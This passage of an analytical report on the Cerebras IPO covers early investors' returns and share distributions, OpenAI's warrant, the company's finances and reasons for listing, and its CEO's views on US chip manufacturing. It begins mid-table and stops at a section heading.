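| Alpha Wave | 12.1 | $310–375 million (estimate) | $2.23 billion | 6–7 | $3.76 billion | $1.41 billion |

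Benchmark itself supplied the $268 million figure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). The Information quotes a person close to Foundation who put that firm's cost at $37 million. The Information could not establish what Eclipse had paid and guessed at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Chernova (2026), in *Cerebras IPO returned billions to early VCs*, gives $145.4 million. The $145.4 million figure has only one source, but it is more believable because Chernova's costs for Benchmark and Foundation agree with the other accounts.

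According to the prospectus, Fidelity bought 19,319,724 shares for $700 million in the autumn of 2025 and 1,123,398 shares for $100 million in early 2026. These purchases account for all 20,443,122 shares it held at the IPO, so its stake cost $800 million. Alpha Wave's cost is less certain. It paid $190 million for 5.4 million shares between 2024 and 2026, and The Information reports earlier purchases at just over $18 a share in 2019 and just under $28 in 2021. If its other 6.6 million shares all came from those two rounds, they cost between $120 million and $185 million.

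Fidelity had the largest stake and the lowest multiple on its investment. Foundation had invested less than a twentieth as much, but its multiple was 16 times as high. Benchmark and Fidelity had gained almost the same amount at the offer price, about $2.99 billion and $2.98 billion, although Fidelity had invested three times as much as Benchmark.

Fidelity had a higher annual rate of return than Foundation. Foundation's multiple of 77 equals a return of about 54% a year if it invested all its money ten years before the IPO. The actual rate was somewhat higher because it invested part of the money later. Fidelity's shares from the autumn of 2025 rose to 5.1 times their cost in about seven and a half months, an annual rate of more than 1,200%. That rate assumes the same growth for a full year, which did not happen. By 1 December, after 14 months, the same shares were worth 3.2 times their cost,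 a return of about 170% a year. Annual rates over periods shorter than a year are therefore a poor way to compare investors.

Fidelity held 2.8 million more shares than Benchmark, but its stake looks smaller if the two are valued at different share prices. Benchmark's stake was worth $5.5 billion at the first-day close, and Fidelity's was worth $3.8 billion at the offer price.

### Benchmark's early and late money

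Benchmark's multiple of 12.2 is an average across purchases with very different returns. The firm first invested in 2016 but put in most of its money in the nine months before the IPO, when it bought about 3.2 million shares for $250 million, or $77.70 each. That leaves about $18 million of its $268 million total for the other 14.4 million shares, or roughly $1.25 each.

Benchmark made these purchases through separate funds:

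| Benchmark fund | Shares | Cost | Cost per share | Multiple at $185 | Multiple at $116.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund VIII (early rounds) | 14,385,347 | About $18 million | About $1.25 | About 148 | About 93 |
| Fund IX (autumn 2025) | 689,990 | $25 million | $36.23 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| AI Infrastructure Fund (early 2026) | 2,527,646 | $225 million | $89.02 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| All | 17,602,983 | $268 million | $15.22 | 12.2 | 7.7 |

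The late purchases accounted for 93% of what Benchmark spent but only 18% of its shares. At the offer price, they had more than doubled in value, gaining about $345 million, while its early $18 million investment had gained about $2.6 billion.

Each fund has its own investors, so possibly none of them earned the average. Someone invested only in Fund VIII had a multiple of about 148 on Cerebras, before the firm's share of the profit, compared with 2.1 for someone invested only in the AI Infrastructure Fund. The Fund VIII figure is approximate because it depends on the $268 million total, which is rounded. An error of $500,000 in that total would change the multiple by about 4.

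Benchmark's late purchases lowered the multiple it could report for Cerebras as a whole, though they did not hurt the early investors. Without those purchases, the multiple would have been about 148, on a stake worth $2.66 billion. The late purchases added about $345 million to Benchmark's gain at the offer price.

### What each group of buyers paid

In 2024 Cerebras sold shares privately at $14.66, nearly 50% below the 2021 price, which left investors from 2021 with a paper loss. The round raised only $85 million. Alpha Wave provided more than half of that, paying $45 million that September for shares that were worth $568 million at the offer price.

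| When bought | Price per share | Multiple at $185 | Multiple at $116.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $16 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| 2019 | Just over $18 | About 10 | About 6.5 |
| 2021 | Just under $28 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| July to September 2024 | $14.66 | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| September to October 2025 | $36.23 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| January to February 2026 | $89.02 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| IPO, May 2026 | $185.00 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
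| First trade on Nasdaq | $350.00 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Investors who bought in 2024 earned a higher multiple in less time than those who bought in 2018, 2019 or 2021. They took a more obvious risk, since Cerebras had cut its share price and had not yet signed the OpenAI contract that later transformed its order book.

According to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*, the company was valued at $8.1 billion in its autumn 2025 funding round and $23 billion in its early 2026 round, including the money raised. Fidelity and another investment firm, Atreides, led the 2025 round. Tiger Global led the 2026 round, and AMD, Feldman's former employer, also took part. The price per share rose about 2.5 times between the two rounds. The OpenAI contract, which Cerebras signed between the rounds in December 2025, is the most likely reason for much of the increase.

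Some employees sold just before that increase. In December 2025 Cerebras bought back 2.16 million shares from staff for $78.1 million, or $36.23 each, the price of the autumn round. The chief financial officer, Robert Komin, and the chief operating officer, Dhiraj Mallick, each sold about $1 million worth. Within about two months, new investors were paying $89.02 a share. At the offer price, the shares employees sold would have been worth $399 million.

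Of the private investors, the 2026 buyers had the least protection from a fall in the share price. Their gain had almost vanished when the stock closed at about $90 on 6 November. The early investors would still have had several times their money if the price had fallen another 80%.

### How the first investors decided

Benchmark, Eclipse and Foundation led Cerebras's first funding round in 2016. Benchmark's decision to invest began with Eric Vishria, a partner who had spent more than a year studying deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's models. Vishria had doubts about meeting a chip company at all. On a 2019 podcast quoted by The Information, he recalled thinking, "What the hell am I doing".

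According to *Cerebras IPO makes billions for Benchmark* (2026), Vishria changed his mind on the third slide of Feldman's presentation. In it, Feldman argued that graphics processors were poorly suited to deep learning and had become standard only because they were about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. Vishria remembers asking himself, "why would a graphics processor be the right thing for AI?"

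The argument did not show that Cerebras could build anything better, and Vishria's colleagues did not know enough about hardware to judge. Bill Gurley, another partner, suggested asking the firm's founders, who had backed an earlier generation of chip companies. One of them, Bruce Dunlevie, met the Cerebras team and thought the task was extremely hard, but said that "if any team can do it, they can do it".

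Eclipse and Foundation had more information to judge by, because partners at both firms already knew Feldman. Pierre Lamond, a veteran of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, had backed Feldman's server company SeaMicro while working at Khosla Ventures. He joined Eclipse in 2015. In a 2017 interview with the Computer History Museum, he said that Feldman was one of the few founders whose second company he had also financed.

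Steve Vassallo of Foundation met Feldman in 2009, when Feldman was raising money for SeaMicro. Vassallo did not invest then but kept in touch, expecting to back whatever Feldman did next. Early Cerebras employees worked in Foundation's office, and Vassallo joined the board.

People tend to remember successful decisions as wiser than they were. Lamond's 2017 interview and Vishria's 2019 podcast are better evidence than most accounts of successful investments because they came before Cerebras had sold much or anyone could know how the investment would turn out. Eclipse's *The Engine of the Intelligent World Goes Public*, which calls the investment an audacious bet against the consensus, dates from the listing and also promotes the firm.

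The investors were right about the team and the limits of graphics processors, but the business did not develop as they had expected. Feldman had presented a chip for training AI models. When Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, it found that the market was not ready, as its founders wrote in the prospectus. Demand grew rapidly later, for inference, so a good part of the return came from a use that was not central to the original plan.

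### Who receives a venture fund's gain

Benchmark, Eclipse and Foundation share the billions in the first table with the investors in their funds. A venture firm raises each fund mostly from outside investors such as pension funds, universities and wealthy families, who are called limited partners. The firm's partners manage the fund through a company called the general partner. When an investment succeeds, the limited partners generally get their money back and most of the profit, and the general partner keeps the rest of the profit, commonly a fifth or more.

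A fund can sell its shares and pay out the cash, or it can hand over the shares themselves in a distribution in kind and let each recipient decide whether to sell. According to a filing by Vassallo, three Foundation funds handed over 1,224,187 Cerebras shares on 21 August 2026, worth about $244 million at the average price Feldman got for his own shares that day. About a quarter of them, 306,087 shares, went to the firm's management companies, which passed them straight on to their members. The rest went to the funds' other partners. Trusts for Vassallo's family received 101,716 shares in all, worth about $20 million.

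That quarter probably combines the firm's share of the profit with the return on money its partners had invested themselves.

Most of Fidelity's Cerebras shares belong to mutual funds and similar pools, in which ordinary savers can invest. The prospectus lists 40 Fidelity funds and accounts. One of the best known, Fidelity Contrafund, had 3.1 million shares, worth $582 million at the offer price. A mutual fund recalculates the value of its units every day, so a saver's account rises or falls with Cerebras's share price even if the fund sells nothing. The effect on any one saver is small because these funds hold many other stocks.

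### Holding, selling and handing over shares

None of the five firms sold shares in the IPO, and the lock-up kept them from selling until 25 June. The Information therefore called Benchmark's and Foundation's multiples "theoretical" returns.

Vishria told Morningstar around the time of the IPO that Benchmark had sold no shares in the offering and planned to keep its stake after the lock-up. Filpo of Fabrica, a smaller investor whose investment had grown more than sevenfold, also had no plans to sell. Vishria argued in an email to Fortune that demand for computing was "not slowing down" (*Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO*, 2026). With billions of dollars at stake, he has good reason to say so, but continued demand would also be a reason to keep the shares.

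Benchmark's largest fund adopted a plan for distributions to its partners on 14 May, the first day of trading, according to a Benchmark filing of August 2026. By 24 August, the fund had parted with 5.5 million of its 14.4 million Cerebras shares. Benchmark's ownership report for 30 June shows that it parted with the first 2.2 million within a week of the first lock-up release.

| Holder | Shares at the IPO | Shares left in late August | Reduction |
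|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, Fund VIII | 14,385,347 | 8,861,375 | 38.4% |
| Benchmark, two later funds | 3,217,636 | 3,217,636 | None |
| Eclipse | 13,466,197 | 8,295,180 | 38.4% |
| Foundation | 15,302,343 | 10,252,572 | 33.0% |

The lock-up releases up to then totalled 38.4% of each holding, so Benchmark's Fund VIII and Eclipse had parted with every share they were allowed to. Eclipse still had its full holding on 11 June, when it converted all its shares to the one-vote class (Susan, 2026). In a later filing, Lior Susan, who founded Eclipse and sits on the Cerebras board, described the most recent reduction, on 19 August, as a distribution of 902,235 shares to Eclipse's partners.

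Distributing shares instead of selling them lets each investor choose when to sell and pay tax, and the fund can count the shares as returned at that day's price. A firm may therefore distribute shares as soon as possible without expecting the price to fall. But doing so is hard to reconcile with a plan to hold them after the lock-up. Vishria's description fits only the later funds, and a second Benchmark filing confirms that the AI Infrastructure Fund still held all the shares it had bought at $89.02.

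Entities that Vishria controls received 110,950 shares from Benchmark on 17 August and sold 68,268 the same day under a trading plan, according to Filings Track's *Cerebras Systems Inc. Director Eric Vishria net acquired ~78,000 shares* (2026). The sale brought in between $15 million and $17 million at the reported prices of about $224 to $250 a share.

A limited partner who received shares in August and sold them at $200 got 71% more than one who waited until the close on 1 December. Both made a large gain if their shares came from one of the early funds. Because returns depended on when each holder sold, the last column of the first table gives the current value of all the shares the firms held at the IPO, including those that now belong to their partners or to other buyers.

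### OpenAI's warrant

OpenAI, a Cerebras customer, could also gain billions of dollars from Cerebras shares. Its warrant, issued in December 2025 alongside the contract to buy computing capacity, covers 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. OpenAI gets the warrant in exchange for its business, so a return multiple makes no sense here. The warrant works more like a rebate on its purchases, paid in shares.

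OpenAI earns the shares in three parts:

| Condition | Shares | Value at $185 | Value at $116.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lends Cerebras $1 billion (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $0.82 billion | $0.52 billion |
| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments | 5,574,171 | $1.03 billion | $0.65 billion |
| Cerebras delivers computing capacity on agreed dates | 23,411,518 | $4.33 billion | $2.73 billion |
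| Total | 33,445,026 | $6.19 billion | $3.91 billion |

The $40 billion test uses a 30-day average share price and counts all classes of shares. With about 223 million shares, passing it required an average price of roughly $179. Cerebras traded far above that in its first weeks, so it almost certainly passed by the end of June.

The Information put OpenAI's stake at roughly $1.8 billion at the offer price, counting only the part likely to vest. The first two conditions together account for $1.86 billion, so the estimate probably covers those. It also reported that OpenAI could receive up to 11% of the company, which matches the full warrant divided by the 305 million fully diluted shares. For that, OpenAI would have to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity, well over twice the 750 megawatts it has committed to.

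OpenAI therefore has some control over the size of its stake in Cerebras. Each further purchase can bring it more shares, and larger orders may also raise the value of the shares it already has. The new shares dilute the stakes of other Cerebras shareholders, who in return get a customer large enough to change what the company is worth.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, personally own Cerebras shares. They held about 89,000 and 77,000 shares in late 2025, according to court filings reported by The Information. Those holdings were worth about $16 million and $14 million at the offer price, and would be worth about $10 million and $9 million at the close on 1 December. The amounts are tiny compared with OpenAI's warrant, but they gave both founders a personal financial interest in Cerebras around the time OpenAI became its most important customer.

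## Why Feldman said the company went public

On the day of the listing, Feldman told CNBC that Cerebras had "tremendous opportunities for growth, and this was the right way to fund our growth". w.media's *Cerebras Systems Inc’s IPO surges at US$ 185 per share* (2026) reports that he also said the company was now large enough to list. In effect, he was arguing that Cerebras was ready to be a public company, that its growth needed more money than it had, and that selling shares to the public was the best way to raise it. The evidence that Cerebras would need the money is strong, but the claim that it was ready is harder to defend.

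### Whether Cerebras was ready

Cerebras's revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025. In No Priors' *The Story Behind Cerebras’ $63 Billion IPO* (2026), a podcast published a week after the listing, Feldman guessed that the company had sold a dozen of its first-generation machines and about 300 of the second. When Fortune asked what had changed since 2024, he said, "We're a stronger company", and mentioned bigger customers, more machines in use and more mature technology.

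The company's profit is less impressive than it looks. Cerebras reported net income, the profit of the whole company, of $237.8 million for 2025, but only $87.9 million of that belonged to holders of common shares. Most of its investors then held preferred shares, which entitled them to part of any profit, so accounting rules assigned the other $150 million or so to those shares. The preferred shares turned into common shares at the IPO, so the distinction matters only for past results.

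Both figures include a one-off gain of $363.3 million that brought in no cash. Cerebras had agreed to sell certain preferred shares at a later date, and its accounts treated this promise as a debt that grew as the shares became more valuable. The growth of the debt cost Cerebras $401.3 million on paper in 2024, most of that year's $481.6 million loss. When the obligation ended in 2025, Cerebras recorded a gain. Without it, the company would have made a loss:

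| Measure of the 2025 result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | $237.8 million profit |
| Net income for common shareholders | $87.9 million profit |
| Net income without the one-off gain | $125.5 million loss |
| Operating result (revenue less the cost of running the business) | $145.9 million loss |
| Cerebras's own adjusted result, which leaves out the gain and pay in shares | $75.7 million loss |

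Cerebras made a profit only in the second quarter of 2025, when it recorded the gain, and lost between $22 million and $26 million in each of the other quarters.

Many growing technology companies list before they make a profit, so the loss alone does not show that Cerebras listed too early. Its dependence on a few customers is a greater weakness. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi provided 62% of revenue in 2025 (about $316 million), and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 provided 24% (about $122 million). All other customers together provided only about $71 million. G42's share had fallen from 85% in 2024, but Cerebras disclosed that accounting rules treat G42 and the university as related parties. Together they provided 86% of revenue in 2025, about the same share as G42 alone the year before.

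Cerebras also disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, flaws that could let a significant error into its accounts. It could list without an auditor's opinion on those controls because US law exempts companies with revenue below $1.235 billion, with some exceptions. Investors had particular reason to care because Feldman had once pleaded guilty to circumventing such controls at another company.

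Cerebras was large enough to list, but its existing business was unprofitable and narrow. Investors in May 2026 were mainly paying for sales it had not yet made.

### The filing Cerebras withdrew

Cerebras first tried to list in September 2024 and withdrew its application in October 2025. AI Productivity's *Cerebras IPO Raises $5.5B, Stock Doubles on First Day of Trading* (2026) attributes the delay to US regulators' concerns about an investment in Cerebras by G42, a company with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi. Their review took about a year. Pipeline Road (2026), citing Crunchbase News, reports instead that Cerebras withdrew because it wanted to continue raising money privately.

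The review probably explains why Cerebras did not list soon after applying. The private money probably better explains why it withdrew the application when it did, because it had just raised $1.1 billion from investors who valued it at $8.1 billion. Feldman discussed the decision in 20VC's *Cerebras CEO, Andrew Feldman on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025), a podcast published on 6 October. In the episode's description, 20VC described the company as "filing to go public soon", so Cerebras had only postponed its listing.

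The old application also no longer described the business well, so Cerebras would have needed to rewrite much of the prospectus anyway. Quarterly revenue had nearly doubled, from $69.8 million in the second quarter of 2024 to $135.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. The company had started its inference service only in August 2024, a month before it applied.

Waiting helped the existing shareholders. At the $185 offer price, the outstanding shares were worth $39.8 billion, almost five times the company's October 2025 valuation. Between those dates Cerebras signed its contract with OpenAI, which changed both what investors would pay and how much money the company needed.

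### What the OpenAI contract requires

Feldman told No Priors that talks with OpenAI became serious in the summer of 2025 and that OpenAI then tested Cerebras's machines. The two companies signed an outline of the agreement on the night before Thanksgiving and the full contract about four weeks later, on 24 December.

OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which the industry measures by the electricity it uses. Cerebras must deliver it in stages between 2026 and 2028, and OpenAI pays for each stage for three or four years, with the right to extend to five. OpenAI can also buy another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. Futuriom's *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (2026) quotes a statement about the deal that describes adding the capacity "in phases, expanding across workloads".

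The contract is worth more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. It requires Cerebras to rent out computing time, which means paying for the machines first and earning the money back over several years. Cerebras had mostly sold machines, and its big customers often paid in advance. In 2024, advance payments rose by $640 million, so its operations brought in $452 million more cash than they used, despite a large loss. In 2025, it spent $382.7 million on property and equipment, mainly for its cloud service, up from $23.4 million in 2024.

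In 2025, Cerebras's cloud and other services cost about 70 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving a $20 billion contract with OpenAI would cost roughly $14 billion over its life. OpenAI's payments would cover much of this as the work proceeds, and the rate could fall as the business grows. But Cerebras must pay for chips, assembly and data centre deposits before OpenAI starts paying for a given stage. Feldman said on No Priors that the company would try to increase manufacturing tenfold in 2026.

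If Cerebras misses the agreed dates, OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract. Cerebras may also have to repay a $1 billion loan from OpenAI immediately if the contract ends for any reason except a serious breach by OpenAI.

However, Cerebras wrote in the prospectus that it could pay for its operations for at least 12 months without the IPO. It had $1.3 billion in cash and government securities at the end of 2025 and received another $2 billion in January 2026, half from investors and half from the OpenAI loan. It still expected to need significant additional capital for its cloud business. Feldman's claim is therefore convincing about the years after 2026, when most of the promised capacity was due, but Cerebras could have waited some months longer to go public.

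The IPO, including the underwriters' extra shares, brought in about $6.2 billion after costs. In its prospectus, Cerebras wrote only in general terms that it planned to use the money for "general corporate purposes", including day-to-day expenses and equipment. The only large sum with a specific purpose was $416 million to pay tax on employees' stock awards.

Feldman was more specific about demand. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying in that interview that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have "vastly more demand for their offering than they have compute". He rejected a comparison with the film *Field of Dreams*, in which a farmer builds a baseball field and hopes that people will come. The signed contract supports him, since OpenAI must buy the first 750 megawatts. The demand still depends on OpenAI's ability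 to pay, which Cerebras listed among its risks.

### Other ways to raise the money

Before the IPO, Cerebras had raised money from private investors, a customer and banks:

| Source | Amount | What Cerebras gave in return |
|---|---|---|
| Private share sale, autumn 2025 | $1.1 billion | Shares at $36.23 each |
| Private share sale, early 2026 | $1.0 billion | Shares at $89.02 each |
| Loan from OpenAI, January 2026 | $1.0 billion | 6% interest, waived on any part repaid in computing capacity |
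| Bank credit line, April 2026 | $250 million, rising to as much as $850 million after the IPO | Interest, and eventually a claim on most of its assets |
| IPO, May 2026 | $5.4 billion after costs | 30 million shares at $185 each |

The IPO raised nearly twice as much as all of Cerebras's private share sales, which Pipeline Road puts at $2.85 billion. To raise $5.4 billion at the last private price, Cerebras would have had to sell about 61 million new shares instead of 30 million, and the new investors would have owned 25% of the company instead of 14%. Private investors would probably have paid more by May than they had in the winter, so the advantage of going public was smaller than these figures suggest, but few private investors can provide billions of dollars at once.

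Feldman made a similar point on No Priors. He said that very few companies, such as the data company Databricks, have been able to raise private money on public-market terms, and that others have to list if they want "super high valuations". He described going public as exchanging specialist investors for a wider group and "reducing your cost of capital a little bit". The cost of capital is the return that investors demand for their money. If they accept a lower return, they pay more for each share, and the company can sell a smaller stake to raise the same sum.

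Cerebras could hardly have borrowed the whole amount. At the 6% rate of the OpenAI loan, interest on $5.4 billion would be $324 million a year, and Cerebras was losing money on revenue of $510 million. The company never has to repay the money it raised by selling shares, and shareholders bear the loss if the business disappoints.

Pipeline Road also reports that Cerebras raised $1.85 billion of debt while private, which makes borrowing look easier than it was. That sum matches the $1 billion OpenAI loan plus the full $850 million bank credit line. But before the IPO, Cerebras could use only $250 million of the credit line, and only to guarantee payments to data centre owners and developers. Access to the full line depended on completing the offering, so selling shares also made it easier for Cerebras to borrow.

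More money from customers would have avoided both interest payments and a large share sale, but it would have worsened the company's main weakness, its dependence on OpenAI for most of its expected growth. Cerebras's contract with OpenAI also bars it from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors. Selling shares to the public was the most practical way to raise such a large sum.

### The other reasons Feldman gave

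A week later, Feldman's main explanation was the company's development rather than money. He said on No Priors that, "more than anything", the IPO was a chance for Cerebras to move from "corporate adolescence to corporate adulthood". This is close to his remark about being large enough to list, but here he described the listing as a way for the company to mature rather than as proof that it already had.

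Feldman saw legitimacy as part of that maturity. He said that large American companies like to do business with other public companies because they can examine their audited accounts. This is plausible when customers need to rely on a supplier for years. Yet Cerebras won its two most prominent customers, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business AWS, while still private. Microsoft came later, though it may have wanted faster inference regardless of the listing. The material weaknesses also made Cerebras's accounts a less persuasive selling point in May.

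Feldman also wanted to offer investors something new. He said Cerebras would be the "first and only for a period of time, AI pure play", meaning a company whose entire revenue comes from AI. Nvidia also sells chips for games, and AMD sells processors for personal computers. The claim is more accurate for chip makers than for the whole stock market, because CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had been public since March 2025. A pure play can attract investors who want to invest only in AI, but it has no other business to fall back on if AI spending declines.

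Feldman answered worries about customer concentration by saying that public investors understand companies like Cerebras and Nvidia, which have a few very large customers. *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO CEO谈AI基础设施真实需求与供应链挑战* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, summarises an interview in which he went further and called the OpenAI order a great advantage rather than a risk. He reasoned that a company learns to serve large customers by serving its first one.

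The later deals with other cloud companies fit this argument, and G42 had played a similar role earlier. Feldman said G42's billion-dollar order let Cerebras change its supply chain and test its machines in large groups. The restriction on selling to OpenAI's competitors is evidence against the argument, because having OpenAI as a customer attracts some buyers but prevents sales to others. Public investors also seem to have worried more than Feldman expected. The share price fell steeply in October after a report about OpenAI using Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's shares fell too.

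Feldman gave less weight to letting employees and early investors sell their shares. On No Priors he said that companies can arrange this without listing. Cerebras had itself bought back some employees' shares. But many employees held stock awards that would become shares only if the company listed or someone bought it. About 4.8 million of these vested with the IPO, worth $888 million before tax at the offer price. The venture capital firms that had invested in 2016 had waited ten years, the usual life of a venture fund. Both groups had a strong interest in a listing whether or not Cerebras needed $5.4 billion.

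### Whether Cerebras sold too cheaply

If Cerebras went public to fund growth, it appears to have given up a lot of money. IPO buyers made a first-day paper gain of $3.8 billion, or $4.3 billion including the underwriters' extra shares, and Cerebras might have raised that money itself at a higher offer price.

Existing shareholders bore the $3.8 billion loss in proportion to their holdings, so Feldman's part, at 4.6% of the company, would have been about $175 million. At the closing price, Cerebras could have raised the same $5.55 billion by selling 17.8 million shares and kept the other 12.2 million.

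But the closing price does not show what investors would have paid for all 30 million shares. On the first day, buyers competed for a small part of the company because the lock-up kept most holders from selling. Chip stocks were also rising fast, and according to w.media, shares of Intel, AMD and the memory maker Micron had each gained more than 80% in a month.

The price then fell below $185 within six weeks. By the 1 December close of $116.77, investors who had bought in the IPO and kept their shares had lost about $2 billion on paper. The reasoning that makes $185 too low in May would make the IPO about $2 billion overpriced in December.

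The orders for 20 times the shares on sale are better evidence, because Cerebras and its banks could see them in advance. Even allowing for exaggerated orders, Cerebras could probably have charged somewhat more than $185. But it had a reason not to charge as much as it could. It named easier access to public investors in the future as one purpose of the IPO, and investors who lose money right away are less likely to buy again.

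Selling in May mattered more than the discount. To raise $5.55 billion at its 1 December share price, Cerebras would have needed to sell 47.5 million shares, 58% more than it did. Judged by the price Cerebras got, Feldman's description of going public as the "right way to fund our growth" looks better now than it did on the evening of the listing.

### What has happened to the business since

Cerebras has grown quickly since the IPO, mostly by renting out computing time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $210.8 million in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier:

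| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and other services | $38.9 million | $141.9 million |
| Machines | $96.8 million | $68.9 million |
| Total revenue | $135.7 million | $210.8 million |

Headlines disagreed on whether revenue beat forecasts because they used different measures. Total revenue was $210.8 million, below the $214.7 million that analysts expected. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) uses "core revenue" of $230.9 million, which was above expectations. The main difference is probably the cost of share warrants given to customers, which accounting rules subtract from revenue. That cost was $36.4 million, more than the $20.1 million gap between the two figures, so core revenue must also leave out something else, possibly the data centre costs that Cerebras passes on to customers.

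The company lost $0.67 a share in the quarter, compared with the $0.14 analysts had expected. The loss was roughly $150 million, about the same as the $155.1 million it recorded for pay in shares, which uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders. Cerebras expected core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for all of 2026.

Cerebras has also become less dependent on a single future customer. Microsoft is the third large cloud company to choose its machines, after AWS and Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026). Feldman promised details of the contract in 2027 and told CNBC that revenue from it could begin in the first quarter of that year. The partnership with Nvidia, announced on 1 December, lets Cerebras sell alongside its largest competitor. Nvidia had already entered Cerebras's part of the market by spending $20 billion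 on inference technology from the chipmaker Groq, and it released a product based on that technology in March.

Cerebras now has more orders than it can fulfil. EconoTimes' *Cerebras’ May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (2026) puts the company's contracted work at $25 billion to $26 billion, about 27 times the core revenue the company expects for 2026. Cerebras disclosed in its November quarterly report that it was behind on the capacity it owed OpenAI, and the delays could continue into 2027.

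Feldman says the industry is held back by data centres rather than chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*, reports that he told a conference on 7 December that the industry was "mostly constrained by data centers at this minute". He said he knew of no data centre project that was on schedule, and that builders in Wyoming were flying in electricians from Denver because they were so short of them. In an earlier interview, summarised by 虎嗅网, he estimated that local opposition was blocking about 40% of approved data centres.

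Feldman has an interest in this explanation because it puts the fault outside Cerebras, but the company had reported the same problem in its prospectus before the IPO. It wrote that data centre problems, including late openings, had already cost it money, that demand for space was very high and that many developers lacked experience. It also warned that a landlord's delay might not release Cerebras from its own deadlines and that any compensation might not cover its losses.

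If Feldman is right, a shortage of money is not currently limiting Cerebras's growth. The IPO proceeds can still help the company compete for data centre space, because owners often want large advance payments or guarantees. Cerebras has also said it may build its own data centres, which would take much more capital than renting.

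## Feldman's warning that American chipmaking could need 15 years

Data centres may be limiting Cerebras today, but the company also relies on TSMC for its chips, and Feldman does not expect American factories to offer an alternative soon. On the day of the listing, he said that expanding advanced chip manufacturing in the United States could take 10 to 15 years.

### What Feldman said

Lahiri (2026), in *Cerebras CEO warns US chip manufacturing catch-up may take 15 years*, reported the range and two reasons for it, complex supply chains and the infrastructure that chip factories need. The headline gives only the 15-year figure and adds the word "catch-up", whereas the article is about expanding American manufacturing. These goals differ, since a country can double its output and still fall further behind if others triple theirs.

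The item appeared on the investment app Pluang as a short, apparently machine-written summary that paraphrases Feldman without quoting him. The range is probably accurate, but he may not have used the words "catching up". In the same remarks, he said he thought computing in space would take another decade.

Feldman explained his view more fully on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast a week later. In the transcript, StationLM's *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip* (2026), he said that a fab, or chip factory, costs $30 billion or $40 billion and takes five or six years to build. That is longer than a presidential term, and he thought the United States was bad at making policy that is "durable across administrations". He also complained of a "strange latticework of local regional building codes". He credited TSMC and Samsung with investing tens of billions of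 dollars in Arizona and Texas, but said the country would have to stay committed for 20 or 25 years because it needs a succession of fabs, each at the cutting edge when built, and the suppliers around them.

Feldman asked for a commitment of 20 or 25 years, which does not contradict the forecast of 10 to 15 years. At the building times he gave, 10 to 15 years is enough to build two fabs one after the other, or three if their construction overlaps.

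Feldman proposed a remedy in the 26 May interview in which he also defended Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI. The episode page, 20VC's *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026), lists among its topics what the United States must change to "build a strategic asset in chips". According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *AI数据中心永远不够用？* (2026), Feldman said that America relies too heavily on TSMC, that American policy has long been inconsistent, and that the country lost the surrounding suppliers as well as the factories when it let chipmaking leave. He wanted TSMC's American plants to be exempt from local rules for 20 years so that the company could build to the same standards as in Taiwan.

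The summary is a paraphrase in another language and contains at least one error. It gives the price of a new memory factory as $4 billion, but Feldman says $40 billion in the dialogue printed below it. The figure of 20 years deserves some caution for the same reason. The complaints about policy and local rules are more reliable because he had made both on *Odd Lots*.

### Four meanings of catching up

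Leading-edge chips are those that come from the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production at the time. A country could catch up with Taiwan in at least four senses:

| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Capability | An American factory makes leading-edge chips in volume |
| Timing | American factories start each new process in the same year as Taiwan |
| Share | American factories make a large part of the world's leading-edge chips |
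| Independence | American factories can supply finished products without packaging, materials or parts from Asia |

Capability and timing differ because each process stays at the leading edge for two or three years. A factory that starts 18 months after Taiwan can still make leading-edge chips for a while, but it is always late. Long construction times add to the problem, since a company that begins building a fab for today's best process will open it in five or six years, when Taiwan will probably have moved on about twice. To match Taiwan's timing, the company has to design the building for a process that does not exist yet.

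Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, prefers to measure chipmaking by America's share. In Fox Business' *Former Intel CEO warns US chip comeback still has long way*, he calls the number of wafers built in America "the only thing that matters". Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* puts the American share of all chip fabrication, including older processes, at 8% in 2024. To raise that share to 20%, American output would have to grow to two and a half times its 2024 level if world output stayed the same, or five times if world output doubled.

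Independence is the hardest of the four. Even Taiwan is not independent in the strict sense, because its factories print circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Feldman did not say which he meant. He probably did not mean capability, because American plants already make some advanced chips. His stress on lost suppliers suggests independence, and his call for a long succession of fabs suggests timing and share. The estimate of 10 to 15 years makes most sense for a broad industry with many of its own suppliers, which is a much larger goal than a few modern factories.

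### Why a chip factory is not enough

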